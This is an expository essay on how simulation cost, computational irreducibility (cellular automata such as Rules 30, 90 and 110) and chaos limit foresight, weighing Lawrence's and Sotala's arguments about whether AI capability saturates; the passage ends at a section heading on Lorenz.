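# How Computational Limits on Simulation and Abstraction Constrain an Intelligent System's Foresight

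## What prediction requires, and why it may limit intelligence

Foresight is the ability to predict what an action will lead to, well enough to choose between actions. Every system that acts, whether a person or a computer program, predicts with limited information and computing power. How much these limits hold back its decisions is a question for computer science, physics and philosophy, and is now disputed in debates about artificial intelligence (AI). Some writers think AI systems could quickly become far more capable than humans. Others reply that the world is too hard to predict for extra intelligence to keep helping.

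### Laplace's ideal predictor

In his 2021 lecture *Laplace's Gremlin*, Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, described a prediction as the result of using compute to combine data with a model. The data are what the predictor has observed. The model is a rule for working out a later state from an earlier one. Compute is the number of operations available for applying the rule to the data.

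In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being, now known as Laplace's demon, that knows every force in nature and the position of every object, and can analyse them all. For this being, "nothing would be uncertain". Lawrence argues in *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026) that Laplace meant the demon as a straw man. Within two pages Laplace adds that a molecule of air moves as lawfully as a planet, and that only human ignorance makes the two look different. His real subject was probability, the tool for predicting despite that ignorance, which Lawrence calls "Laplace's gremlin".

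### The terms, and a van with twenty parcels

Suppose a van leaves a depot at nine o'clock with twenty parcels, and a dispatcher wants to tell the last customer when the van will arrive.

The dispatcher could predict the journey street by street. A program starts from the van's position, applies a rule for how long the first street takes, and uses the result as the starting point for the second street, and so on to the last address. This is *simulation*: computing a system's future by applying a model of its rules step after step. Or the dispatcher could note that the round is 60 kilometres long and that vans average 20 kilometres an hour, stops included, and promise the parcel for noon. The average speed is an *abstraction*, a simplified description that keeps some features of a system and drops the rest. One division has replaced thousands of steps. (The street-by-street program also leaves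 things out, such as the driver's mood and the pressure in the tyres. A fully exact simulation would have to include every other road user in the city.)

Either prediction can go wrong in three ways.

*Initial-condition error* is error in the predictor's knowledge of the starting state. If the predictor assumes the van left at nine but it left at five past, every predicted arrival is five minutes early. The error stays the same size all morning unless the late start puts the van behind the school traffic, in which case it grows. In chaotic systems, such errors grow exponentially.

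*Model error* is error in the rules the model uses to move from one state to the next. Suppose the program allows two minutes at each doorstep and the true average is three. Even if the starting state is exactly right, the prediction is a minute out after one delivery and nineteen minutes out by the time the van reaches the twentieth address.

*Irreducible uncertainty* is the uncertainty that remains for any predictor with the same observations, however much computing power it has. At the eleventh address, a customer will spend four minutes looking for her glasses before she signs, and nothing the dispatcher can observe at nine o'clock reveals this. Such uncertainty is irreducible only relative to the available observations. The firm could remove some of it by asking customers beforehand whether they would be ready at the door.

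The *forecast horizon* is how far ahead a prediction stays more accurate than a stated baseline. For the dispatcher, a fair baseline is the average time the van reached each address over the past month. The simulation will easily beat that average for the first few stops, but its errors accumulate. If by the fifteenth stop they are as large as the ordinary day-to-day variation in arrival times, the horizon is about fifteen stops, and the dispatcher could predict later arrivals just as well from the average.

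### Lawrence's argument that intelligence saturates

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how machines might come to exceed human cognitive performance in virtually every domain, and argued that the last stage of this rise could be fast. Lawrence objected in 2016 that Bostrom had left out uncertainty almost entirely.

1. Exact simulation of a complex world grows exponentially in cost as the prediction reaches further ahead.
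2. An intelligent system therefore has to predict from abstractions. They make prediction affordable, but they differ from the world in unknown ways, which adds model error.
3. This error accumulates as the prediction moves forward, until past some horizon the prediction is useless.
4. Intelligent decisions depend on predictions, since a system values an action by what it expects the action to bring about.
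5. So there is a limit to how intelligent a system can be. Gains in intelligence saturate.

The argument is plausible as a whole, but each step claims more than it seems to.

The computation needed for a prediction grows exponentially when the predictor does not know what will happen next and tries to follow every possibility. If a van meets twenty sets of traffic lights, each red or green, there are 2^20 possible sequences, a little over a million. With thirty sets there are more than a billion. When fixed rules determine what happens next, the computation can grow only in proportion to the time simulated. In John Conway's Game of Life, for example, each cell in a grid is live or empty, and its next state depends only on its current state and how many of its neighbours are live. Running a grid of a million cells for a thousand steps takes a billion updates, and running it for two thousand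 steps takes two billion.

Abstraction can remove that growth, sometimes with no loss of accuracy. If every red light delays the van by forty seconds, only the number of reds affects its arrival time, so a million sequences can be reduced to twenty-one totals. If a red on the ring road delays it by four minutes and a red beside the depot by ten seconds, the number of reds no longer determines the arrival time, and using only that number introduces error. Lawrence believes the world is mostly like the second case, but this is an empirical claim that could be true in some domains and false in others.

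In the step about accumulating error, Lawrence makes two distinct claims. He writes that beyond a certain time frame further computing power does not help, because uncertainty dominates. He also writes that reducing model error takes exponentially more computation, which would still allow foresight to grow slowly. If each extra hour of foresight doubles the computation required, a thousandfold increase in compute adds about ten hours. Computing power stops helping only when more computation cannot reduce the remaining uncertainty, and new observations can move that limit.

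A prediction that is useless for one purpose can still be useful for another. Lawrence himself notes that forecasters use different models for the weather and the climate, although the physical system is the same. The dispatcher who cannot predict the minute of the last delivery may still know that the van is back by one o'clock on nine days out of ten.

Lawrence defines intelligence as the use of information to make decisions that save energy in a given task, so intelligence requires prediction by definition. He infers that a system that understands the limits of its predictions will often do best to gather more data and act later, and he faults Bostrom for describing machines that pursue a plan with unshakeable confidence. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's scenarios, but it also weakens Lawrence's own argument. A dispatcher who can telephone the last customer again at eleven does not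 need a perfect forecast at nine. Good decisions require less foresight than step 4 suggests when a system can wait and correct itself, and more when it must commit early and cannot go back.

Lawrence compares the growth of intelligence to that of precision in machine tools. Tools that made more precise tools set off a runaway improvement, far beyond what a human hand could achieve, until precision met physical limits. He expects intelligence to saturate in the same way, though he tends to agree with Bostrom that the saturation point is far above the human level. He doubts only that the results would be as unimaginable as Bostrom claims, since computers already far outdo people at predicting the weather and nobody finds that hard to imagine. He also grants that machines may already predict human behaviour better than humans do, because they have so much data about it.

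### The search for an impossibility theorem

Lawrence has since taken a stronger position. In *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025), he imagines the carmakers of 1925 all promising a car that needs no fuel, and he calls the promise of superintelligence just as silly. He specifies in a footnote that he means a "superintelligence singularity", or runaway self-improvement. In slides for an October 2026 talk, *Information and Intelligence*, Lawrence (2026) asks whether perpetual motion and the singularity share the same fundamental impossibility.

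The proposed link between intelligence and thermodynamics is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast gas molecules from slow ones and so seems to create a temperature difference without using energy. This would violate the second law of thermodynamics, but one way to resolve the conflict is Landauer's principle, that erasing information gives off heat. The demon must eventually erase its records, so its decisions require energy, and by extension so does any intelligence.

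This is good evidence that some limit exists, but it does little to show that the limit is near. At room temperature, Landauer's minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per erased bit. In *Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility*, Lawrence himself remarks that at everyday scales an engine would have to burn an internet's worth of data each second before information affected its efficiency.

His other approach starts from Laplace. Perfect prediction fails, he writes, because the laws and data are not fully available and because the computation is irreducible, meaning that some processes can't be predicted with much less work than it takes to run them. He asks whether proving that the laws, the data or the computation is irreducible would amount to an impossibility theorem for intelligences like Laplace's demon. He answers "I don't know" and describes the ideas as only suggestive.

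Even if someone proves the theorem, it may settle less than he hopes. It would rule out Laplace's demon, but Bostrom's case requires only a system that predicts much better than people do. A limit can leave a lot of room for improvement, as it did for early steam engines. In the nineteenth century, Sadi Carnot showed that no engine can turn more than a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, where the two temperatures are those between which it runs. Engineers can use this number to calculate how far an engine is from the limit, but nobody has produced such a number for foresight.

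### Sotala's reply

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, by Kaj Sotala, published in the journal *Physica Scripta* in 2017, is the most direct answer to Lawrence's 2016 argument. Sotala accepts most of Lawrence's premises, including that data uncertainty, model uncertainty and computing time limit the accuracy of any long-term prediction. He also links intelligence to prediction more closely than Lawrence does. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Sotala starts from this definition and treats a system as intelligent to the extent that it can learn from few observations which of its actions will best serve its goals.

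Sotala argues that the existence of limits to prediction does not imply that humans are close to them, or that going from below human ability to above it must take a long time.

His evidence that a system could surpass the human level comes partly from the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how experts imagine the course of events. According to Klein, people's mental simulations involve about three causal factors and six changes of state, and Klein suspects that working memory sets this limit. Computer models can use thousands or tens of thousands of variables. If Klein is right, working memory at least partly limits human foresight, and a system without that limit could predict further ahead.

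Better prediction may not need exponentially more variables either. Klein describes a professor who predicted fairly accurately how the Polish economy would respond to the change from socialism to a market economy, using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Less sophisticated experts could name only inflation and unemployment, and built no simulation. The professor did not account for the government's caution about closing unproductive plants, and Sotala suggests that adding this factor might have improved the forecast considerably. This is a single anecdote told after the event, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it illustrates Sotala's point that the choice of variables can matter more than their number.

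Skill can also be valuable when outcomes are uncertain. Sotala cites Klein and Daniel Kahneman, another psychologist, on poker and warfare, where the outcome stays substantially uncertain but the best moves reliably raise the chance of success. A system that slightly improved its odds in each of many decisions could gain a great deal without predicting far ahead.

His case about speed is weaker. Larger simulations need better hardware or better algorithms, and he thinks research that is mostly theoretical and mathematical could produce the algorithms. But his own review of expertise contains evidence against this. Weather forecasters become good because they soon learn whether each forecast was right, while intelligence analysts often never find out. A system that must learn from such feedback cannot learn faster than the feedback arrives, unless it can get the same lessons from data it already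 has.

Sotala softened his conclusion during revision. The early preprint, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), quotes the core of Lawrence's argument at length, and its abstract says that the limits of prediction hardly pose a meaningful upper bound on AI's capabilities. It adds that there is no "nontrivial" lower bound on how long a system would need to reach a superhuman level, and that AI systems becoming dominant within days or weeks remains plausible. The revised abstract omits all of this and claims only that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence. The milder version is easier to defend, because having no lower bound means not knowing how long the rise would take, which is as compatible with decades as with days.

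### Three separate questions

Much of the apparent disagreement between Lawrence and Sotala comes from treating three questions as one: whether foresight has a limit, how far that limit is above present ability, and how fast a system can approach it.

The dispatcher's case shows that the answers are independent. Suppose predictions for the last parcel are now wrong by forty minutes on average, and no predictor could get below ten with the available observations. Then a limit exists, and current predictions are far from it. We still can't tell from these facts whether the firm will get from forty minutes to fifteen by installing new software over a weekend, or only after ten years of recording how long customers take to answer the door.

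Lawrence and Sotala both accept that a limit exists. They also roughly agree on how far away it is, or did in 2016, when Lawrence placed saturation far above the human level. They disagree about how quickly a system could approach it, and the exponential growth in computation described in step 1 would matter a great deal here if it held generally. If looking *h* hours ahead takes 2^*h* operations, a system with *C* operations can look log₂ *C* hours ahead. If its compute then grows exponentially, doubling every year, its foresight grows by only one hour a year. Sotala would consider hours of foresight the wrong measure, since a small gain in the accuracy or range of predictions might greatly increase what a system can do. Sebastian Benthall, another critic of Bostrom, has also analysed prediction with the question of speed in mind.

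Each of these claims needs evidence of its own, and the sections that follow test them in this way:

| Claim or question | Where the evidence comes |
|---|---|
| Exact simulation is too expensive (premise 1) | "When a process can only be predicted by running it"; for branching futures, "Planning when possible futures multiply" |
| Abstraction adds model error (premise 2) | "Predicting from a coarser description" |
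| Errors accumulate until the prediction is useless (premise 3) | "How small errors in measurement limit the forecast horizon"; "How errors build up in learned simulators" |
| Good decisions depend on long predictions (premise 4) | "Planning when possible futures multiply" |
| How far above human ability does the limit lie? | "How well people and AI systems forecast human affairs" |
| How fast can a system approach it? | "What a system can learn without new data"; "How fast capability could grow on fixed computing power" |
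| Intelligence saturates (the conclusion, 5) | "What the limits on foresight do and do not imply" |

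## When a process can only be predicted by running it

Lawrence's first premise, that exact simulation requires too much computation, matters only where a predictor has to simulate. Someone can work out the day of the week a thousand days after a Monday without counting through the days. Dividing a thousand by seven leaves a remainder of six, so the answer is Sunday. For other processes nobody has found such a shortcut, and for some there is good reason to think none exists. Cellular automata are among the simplest processes that include both kinds, some with a shortcut and some with no known shortcut.

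### Rule 90 and Rule 30

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each live (1) or dead (0). All the cells change together, step by step, and a cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its left and right neighbours. Three cells have eight possible arrangements, and a rule assigns a next state to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram recalls in *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024) that he ran them on a computer in 1981. *Threshold-based Network Structural Dynamics* (2021) sets out his numbering, which gives the rules their names. The next states for 111, 110, 101 and so on down to 000, written in that order, form the rule's number in binary.

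Rule 90 is 01011010 in binary. Under it, a cell is live at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is live now. Rule 30 is 00011110, which *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) writes as L XOR (C OR R), where L is the left neighbour, C the cell itself and R the right neighbour. The next state is live if L is live, or if at least one of C and R is live, but not if both of these hold. Here both rules start from a single live cell, with dots for dead cells:

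| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `······1······` | `······1······` |
| 1 | `·····1·1·····` | `·····111·····` |
| 2 | `····1···1····` | `····11··1····` |
| 3 | `···1·1·1·1···` | `···11·1111···` |
| 4 | `··1·······1··` | `··11··1···1··` |
| 5 | `·1·1·····1·1·` | `·11·1111·111·` |
| 6 | `1···1···1···1` | `11··1····1··1` |

Rule 90 can be predicted without running it. At each step, a cell becomes live only if exactly one of its two neighbours was live. Starting from a single live cell, the cell at position x is therefore live after t steps if an odd number of routes lead to it from the starting cell in t single moves left or right. Every such route has (t+x)/2 moves to the right, so the number of routes is the binomial coefficient C(t, (t+x)/2). For t = 6 and x = −2 this is C(6, 2) = 15, which is odd, so the cell is live, as in the table. If t+x is odd, or x is more than t cells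 from the start, there are no routes and the cell is dead.

A predictor can tell whether the binomial coefficient C(n, k) is odd without calculating it. The coefficient is odd exactly when k, written in binary, has no 1 in a place where n has a 0. Six is 110 and two is 010, so C(6, 2) is odd. At step one million, n has twenty binary digits, so twenty comparisons determine the state of any cell. Running the rule that far takes about a trillion updates, because the pattern widens by two cells at every step. The shortcut also works for other starting rows. The predictor finds the pattern that each live cell in the starting row would produce alone, and a later cell is live if it is live in an odd number of these patterns.

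This method fails for Rule 30 because under OR two live cells have the same effect as one, so the separate patterns no longer add up. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten, 2011) reported that nobody knew a way to compute an arbitrary cell of Rule 30 without running the system. Some cells are still easy to predict. From step 2 on, every row begins 1, 1, 0 from the left, and the fourth cell is dead at even steps and live at odd ones. This follows from the rule, so we can tell that the fourth cell is dead at step one billion. Nobody has found a similar shortcut for the column below the starting cell.

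### Wolfram's claim and the search for a definition

Wolfram conjectured that most processes without obviously simple behaviour are computationally irreducible, so that nobody can predict them with much less work than it takes to run them. He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence. A predictor is itself a process that computes, and he holds that its computations are at most as sophisticated as those of the system it predicts, so it cannot systematically reach the outcome in fewer steps. The principle is a hypothesis about nature, not a theorem. He adds that every irreducible process contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that a predictor can work out with little computation. The left edge of Rule 30 is a small example. He thinks science has succeeded by working mostly inside such pockets.

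Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, note that Wolfram's book *A New Kind of Science* gives examples and implications of irreducibility but no exact formal definition. A definition is harder to find than it looks because for any single question, such as the middle cell of Rule 30 at step one million, there is a very fast program that just prints the right answer and stops. The definition therefore has to be limited to programs that work for every step number.

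It also has to ignore speed-ups by a fixed factor, because these are nearly always available. For example, a program can advance an elementary automaton five steps at a time by looking up each block of twenty cells in a table that gives the states of the block's middle ten cells five steps later. The table has about a million entries. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) cites a general theorem to this effect for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

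Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed that a function f is irreducible if every efficient program for f(n) has to compute something close to f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n−1). The powers of three fail this test because a program can square 3^50 to get 3^100, skipping most of the powers in between. The row of a cellular automaton after n steps might pass it. The definition is stricter than a limit on speed because it also requires particular intermediate results. Krumm and Müller object that nobody knows how many functions satisfy it. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) uses the simpler condition that, for almost all starting states, the time needed to predict step t grows at least in proportion to t.

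Under any definition, the main difficulty is showing that a particular process has no shortcut. Zenil and colleagues read Wolfram's principle as a claim about knowledge, so shortcuts may exist that nobody knows how to find. The irreducibility of Rule 30 is a plausible conjecture, based on the fact that nobody has found a shortcut in decades.

### What mathematicians have proved

More is known for certain about Rule 110, in which a dead cell comes alive if its right neighbour is live, and a live cell dies if both neighbours are live (Cook, 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). Matthew Cook proved that the rule is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation a computer can. The starting row holds the program and its data. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) divides the proof into two results. The first is that cyclic tag systems can imitate any computer,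 and the second is that Rule 110 can imitate cyclic tag systems. A cyclic tag system repeatedly deletes the first symbol of a string and, depending on that symbol, adds a fixed word at the end. So anyone who could predict Rule 110 from every starting row could predict every computer program.

Rule 110's universality does not determine how quickly it can imitate a computer. Researchers at first assumed that it would need exponentially many steps, in which case a large shortcut for predicting Rule 110 would not have helped with ordinary programs. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods then showed that a polynomial number of steps is enough, and that predicting the rule is *P-complete*. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in P is P-complete if a very fast method for solving it with many parallel processors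 would yield such a method for every problem in P.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) conclude that predicting Rule 110 is inherently serial, meaning that the steps must be computed one after another, however many processors are available. They acknowledge that this depends on the conjecture that some problems in P cannot be solved efficiently in parallel, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. Even if the conjecture is true, P-completeness rules out only very large savings in time. A parallel method that predicted t steps in the time of √t steps would not contradict it.

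Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the *time hierarchy theorem* in the 1960s without relying on any unproven conjecture. They showed that computers given sufficiently more time can solve problems that they could not solve before. According to Krumm and Müller, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied Hartmanis and Stearns's method to prediction. Suppose a predictor could always work out what a program will decide within time T, and always finished early. Someone could then write a program that runs the predictor on itself and does the opposite of what it predicts, making the prediction wrong. So any general method for predicting decisions made within time T must sometimes take longer than T. This program is built specifically to defeat the predictor, and the theorem does not show how often natural processes are similarly hard to predict.

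Some questions about an unlimited future have no general method of solution. The best-known example is the halting problem, since no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Rule 110 can run any program, so some questions about its future have no general solution either. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) cites one from Cook: given the middle segment of a starting row, will a pattern called F ever appear? For a fixed number of steps, the question is easy in principle, because anyone can run the rule and check.

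A machine called Antihydra illustrates how different the two kinds of question can be. It is a Turing machine with six internal states that starts on a blank tape, and nobody knows whether it ever halts. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, give rules for its run that come down to a counter *a* and a number *n*, at first 0 and 4:

- If *n* is even, *a* goes up by 2 and *n* becomes 3*n*/2 + 2.
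- If *n* is odd, *a* goes down by 1 and *n* becomes (3*n* + 3)/2. If *a* is already 0, the machine halts.

The pairs run (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36). Each jump covers a stretch of the machine's run, and because *n* grows by about half each time, a hundred jumps cover more than 10^36 individual steps. Even with this shortcut, the long-run question remains open, though there is a good informal forecast. If even and odd numbers came up equally often, the counter would rise by half a unit per jump on average, and once large it would be very unlikely to fall back to zero.

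Lawrence has asked whether some impossibility theorem rules out Laplace's demon. One does if the demon is part of the universe it predicts. In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, Wolpert proved that no physical computer can correctly answer every question about the universe that someone can put to it. The proof, a version of the liar paradox, assumes that a second, equally powerful computer could exist. Suppose computers A and B never make mistakes. Someone asks A, "Will B answer yes?", and asks B, "Will A answer no?" If A answers yes, then B must answer yes, which means A answers no. If A answers no, then B must answer no, which means A answers yes. Both cases are contradictory, so at least one of the computers must get its question wrong.

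Wolpert's result applies to infinitely fast computers, and even to a computer whose input already contains the correct answer. It does not depend on chaos or unproved conjectures. But it guarantees only one mistake, so it is consistent with a computer that is right about everything except a few contrived questions. Wolpert also points out that the "computer" may include human beings, who must therefore also be wrong sometimes.

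### Can neural networks skip the steps?

In *Can AI Solve Science?* Wolfram tested whether a neural network could learn shortcuts from examples. He trained a network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of how one automaton, 64 cells wide, develops, then gave it the first part of a run to continue. The network was basically right when the behaviour was simple but often only roughly right when it was complicated, and after a small mistake the rest of the continuation got worse. A second network, which had to predict the paths of three bodies under gravity directly from their starting positions and velocities, also did well only on simple paths.

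Wolfram takes these failures as evidence of irreducibility, but they are weak evidence because a small network may miss a shortcut that exists. Wolfram himself noted that the first network's error had sometimes dropped suddenly during training, and that he could not rule out further drops.

His experiment combined working out a rule's next step with jumping over several steps at once, but later tests separate the two. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) tested small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each transformer saw ten successive rows of twenty cells, produced by a rule that had not occurred in its training. It predicted 95% of rows entirely correctly one step ahead, 40% two steps ahead, and less than 25% three or four steps ahead. Adding layers helped a good deal, but widening them made little difference. Networks that learned to write out each intermediate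 row were almost perfect up to four steps ahead.

*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect over a longer distance. The network read four rows of 24 cells, then had to give the first cell of each row after 32 steps of Rule 110. With one pass over each row, it got all four answers right about 10% of the time, against 6% for guessing. Two passes raised this to about 20%, and three or four to above 30%.

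A network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of successive operations, so the theory of serial problems would lead us to expect both results. They do not confirm the theory, which concerns how difficulty grows as problems get larger without limit. The rules in the first experiment looked two cells to each side, so a cell four steps ahead depended on only seventeen cells of the current row, and a lookup table would have been enough for any one rule. Lee and colleagues also limit their claims to a fixed amount of training and do not argue that the network could never learn the task.

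Working out single steps is much easier for a network with a suitable design. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, gave networks eight successive states of a 64-cell grid and had them predict the next eight, under a rule absent from training. A standard convolutional network, a kind usually applied to images, got 96.3% of cells right, but only 18.9% of its predictions were right in all 512 cells. Guo and Liu then changed the design so that the network stored each observed situation together with what followed it. Several such networks got more than 99% of predictions right, and one with only 2,600 parameters made no errors on the unseen rules.

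*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network trained on single steps of Rule 110. If the network computes every step exactly, no error accumulates, and it can run the rule for as many steps as time allows.

*Beyond Memorization* also tested large language models, using a story about friends around a table who raise or lower their hands according to a hidden rule. With seven friends, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted 72% of rounds correctly one round ahead and 69% four rounds ahead, a small decline that makes sense if the model worked through the rounds in its written reasoning. It did worse on rules with more complex behaviour, and no model reached 10% with twenty friends and a wider rule. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

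AI systems have since found shortcuts. Dos Santos and colleagues built a system on Gemini that examines the recorded run of a Turing machine, guesses rules that cover many steps at once, and proves them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It produced Antihydra-like rules for eleven six-state machines that had no documented analysis, though whether these machines ever halt is still unknown. For fourteen other six-state machines, it mostly proved rules similar to those people had already found. Out of 1,094 machines whose halting was unresolved, the system identified only fifty as promising. It therefore found pockets of reducibility that human researchers had not described, but found none in most of the machines.

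### What the limits imply for AI

Wolfram's answer to whether AI can solve all of science is "inevitably and firmly no", which is convincing if "all" is taken literally. But people and AI systems face the same irreducible processes. If neither can skip the steps, the advantage goes to whichever can carry them out faster or find more of the pockets where shortcuts exist.

A computer can provide useful foresight just by running faster than the process it simulates. Suppose a physical device ran Rule 30 at one row a second. It would take more than eleven days to reach the millionth row, while a computer that made a trillion cell updates a second would get there in about a second. Irreducibility allows this because the computer still carries out every step, but it rules out predicting the device with hardly any computation, as is possible with Rule 90.

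Liu and colleagues believe that predicting physical systems is inherently serial. If they are right, doubling the number of processors will not double how far ahead an AI system can predict. Predicting further ahead would require more successive steps, and so faster processors or more time. They acknowledge that their argument concerns the worst case, and that a parallel method may handle most cases that arise in practice. They also acknowledge that an approximate answer may be accurate enough and much easier to compute. They give the example that a computer can quickly tell whether a large number is prime, although nobody knows a fast way to find its factors.

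Approximation may help predict even systems that look irreducible. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found automata whose large-scale features are predictable, even though there seems to be no shortcut for predicting their detailed behavior. This result belongs with "Predicting from a coarser description".

### When simulation becomes exponentially expensive

A single run from a known starting state does not require the exponential amount of computation in Lawrence's premise, as the Game of Life on a fixed grid has already shown. Even when the active region widens as the automaton runs, the amount of computation grows far more slowly than exponentially. Zwirn gives the total for n steps as roughly n² for a typical elementary automaton and roughly n³ for the Game of Life. Predicting twice as many steps therefore takes about four times as much computation for the elementary automaton and eight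 times as much for the Game of Life.

A simulation can still require too much computation to run. A litre of air contains more than 10^22 molecules, so nobody can simulate it molecule by molecule for even one step. But this difficulty comes from the size of the system, and each step requires the same amount of computation however far ahead the prediction goes.

In quantum mechanics, prediction gets harder much faster as the system grows. To describe n particles that can each be in two states, an ordinary computer generally has to store 2^n numbers, called amplitudes, which is about 10^15 for fifty particles. Nobody has found a general way to avoid this on an ordinary computer or proved that none exists. Here, too, the growth is exponential in the number of particles, not in how far ahead the prediction reaches.

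Searching for a starting state that leads to a desired result can also take exponential time. Scott Aaronson's *Book Review* of *A New Kind of Science* considers this problem for Rule 110, where the task is to decide whether any starting row that meets a certain condition produces a given final row in exactly t steps. He expected the problem to be NP-complete for some conditions, but he lacked an efficient way for Rule 110 to imitate a computer, which Neary and Woods later supplied. Every known general method for NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case, though it is unproved that this must be so. A planner who searches for actions with a desired outcome has a problem of the same form, and "Planning when possible futures multiply" covers how that problem grows.

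When the starting state is unknown, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the prediction. In an elementary cellular automaton, a cell's state after t steps can depend on 2t + 1 cells of the starting row. For twenty steps, that is 41 cells, which have about two trillion possible combinations of states if all of them are unknown. Each further step multiplies that number by four.

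Few predictors need to check every combination of the 41 starting cells. Under Rule 90, only four of those cells affect the answer, so checking sixteen combinations is enough. Under Rule 30, a predictor could run 10,000 random starting rows and count how often the cell being predicted ends up live. This would estimate its probability of being live to within about one percentage point, but an outcome that occurs once in a million rows would probably not appear in the sample.

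## How small errors in measurement limit the forecast horizon

Someone who runs Rule 30 knows its starting row exactly, but nobody knows the starting state of the atmosphere, or even of a ball on a table, that well. The error from imperfect measurement stays small in many systems but grows exponentially in chaotic ones. A faster computer produces the forecast sooner but doesn't reduce this error.

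This happens even in a simple process that takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, drops the whole part, and repeats. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left and dropping the whole part deletes the leading digit, so 0.1011 becomes 0.011 and then 0.11. Someone who has measured the first twenty binary digits of the starting number loses one of them at each step, and after twenty steps knows only that the number is between 0 and 1.

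This process is computationally reducible, because the number after n steps is the fractional part of 2^n times the starting number, which takes little work to calculate. Rule 30 started from a known row has no measurement error, but there is no known shortcut for predicting it. Chaos and irreducibility can therefore each limit prediction without the other.

### The chaos formula

Suppose the error in the starting state is δ and grows exponentially at a rate λ, so that after time t it is δe^(λt). The forecast is useful until the error reaches some tolerated size Δ. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

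T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The rate λ is the system's *Lyapunov exponent*, and 1/λ is its *Lyapunov time*, the time an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. The formula is approximate because the growth rate varies from moment to moment, and because an error stops growing once it is as large as the system's normal range of variation.

The forecast horizon grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so each tenfold improvement in precision adds 2.3 Lyapunov times. Heninger and Johnson (2023) call these logarithmic returns in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. They argue that chaos sets a low ceiling on some skills for any intelligence. They also observe that weather forecasts have improved at a roughly linear rate, and guess that this is what exponentially growing computing power achieves on a problem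 that gets exponentially harder.

How much this limit matters depends on the system's Lyapunov time. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), convection in the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but its Lyapunov time is probably at least 100,000 years, so chaos does not prevent predicting it over a human lifetime. The Lyapunov time for chaos in neurons is typically less than a second.

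AI Impacts concludes that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate possible copy would stop matching it within a second. The formula gives a slightly longer horizon. A copy that starts out accurate to one part in a million would match the brain for ln(1,000,000), or about fourteen, Lyapunov times, which could be several seconds. But neurons behave chaotically only in some conditions, and nobody has established how much chaos affects what a whole brain does.

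### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger worked out an example for AI Impacts in which every quantity in the formula is known. A ball moves without friction between three round disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius of R = 2 centimetres, and the gaps between the disks are L = 5 centimetres wide. A player wants to know how many hits ahead it is possible to predict which disk the ball will hit.

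1. The ball approaches a disk along a line that misses the centre by a distance b. It strikes the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A small error db in the ball's line therefore causes an error dθ = db/(R cos θ) in the angle.
2. The ball leaves at the same angle to the surface as it arrived, so the error in its direction after the bounce is 2dθ.
3. It then travels at least a distance L to the next disk. By that time its possible paths are at least 2L dθ apart, which equals 2L db/(R cos θ). Since cos θ is at most 1, the error has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, or 5.

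In twelve bounces, an error the size of an atom, 10^-10 metres, grows by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. This is larger than the radius of a disk, so the player can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk.

With λ = ln 5 per bounce and a tolerated error of 2 centimetres, the formula gives the same answer, a horizon of 11.9 bounces. Measuring ten times more finely adds ln 10/ln 5, or about 1.4 bounces. A player who knew the ball's position to a thousandth of a millimetre could predict about six bounces, and would need to measure ten thousand times more finely to predict twelve.

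AI Impacts puts the limit for any intelligence at twelve bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out any useful precision below the size of an atom. The principle is much less restrictive for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, it allows the error to be as small as about 10^-17 metres, which would make about 22 bounces predictable. In practice, the vibration of the atoms in the ball and disks would interfere well before that. Even without this interference, ten million times the precision would let the player predict only ten more bounces.

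People can still play pinball well because they catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps where its path is not chaotic. "Planning when possible futures multiply" discusses this strategy.

### Lorenz's fixed limit

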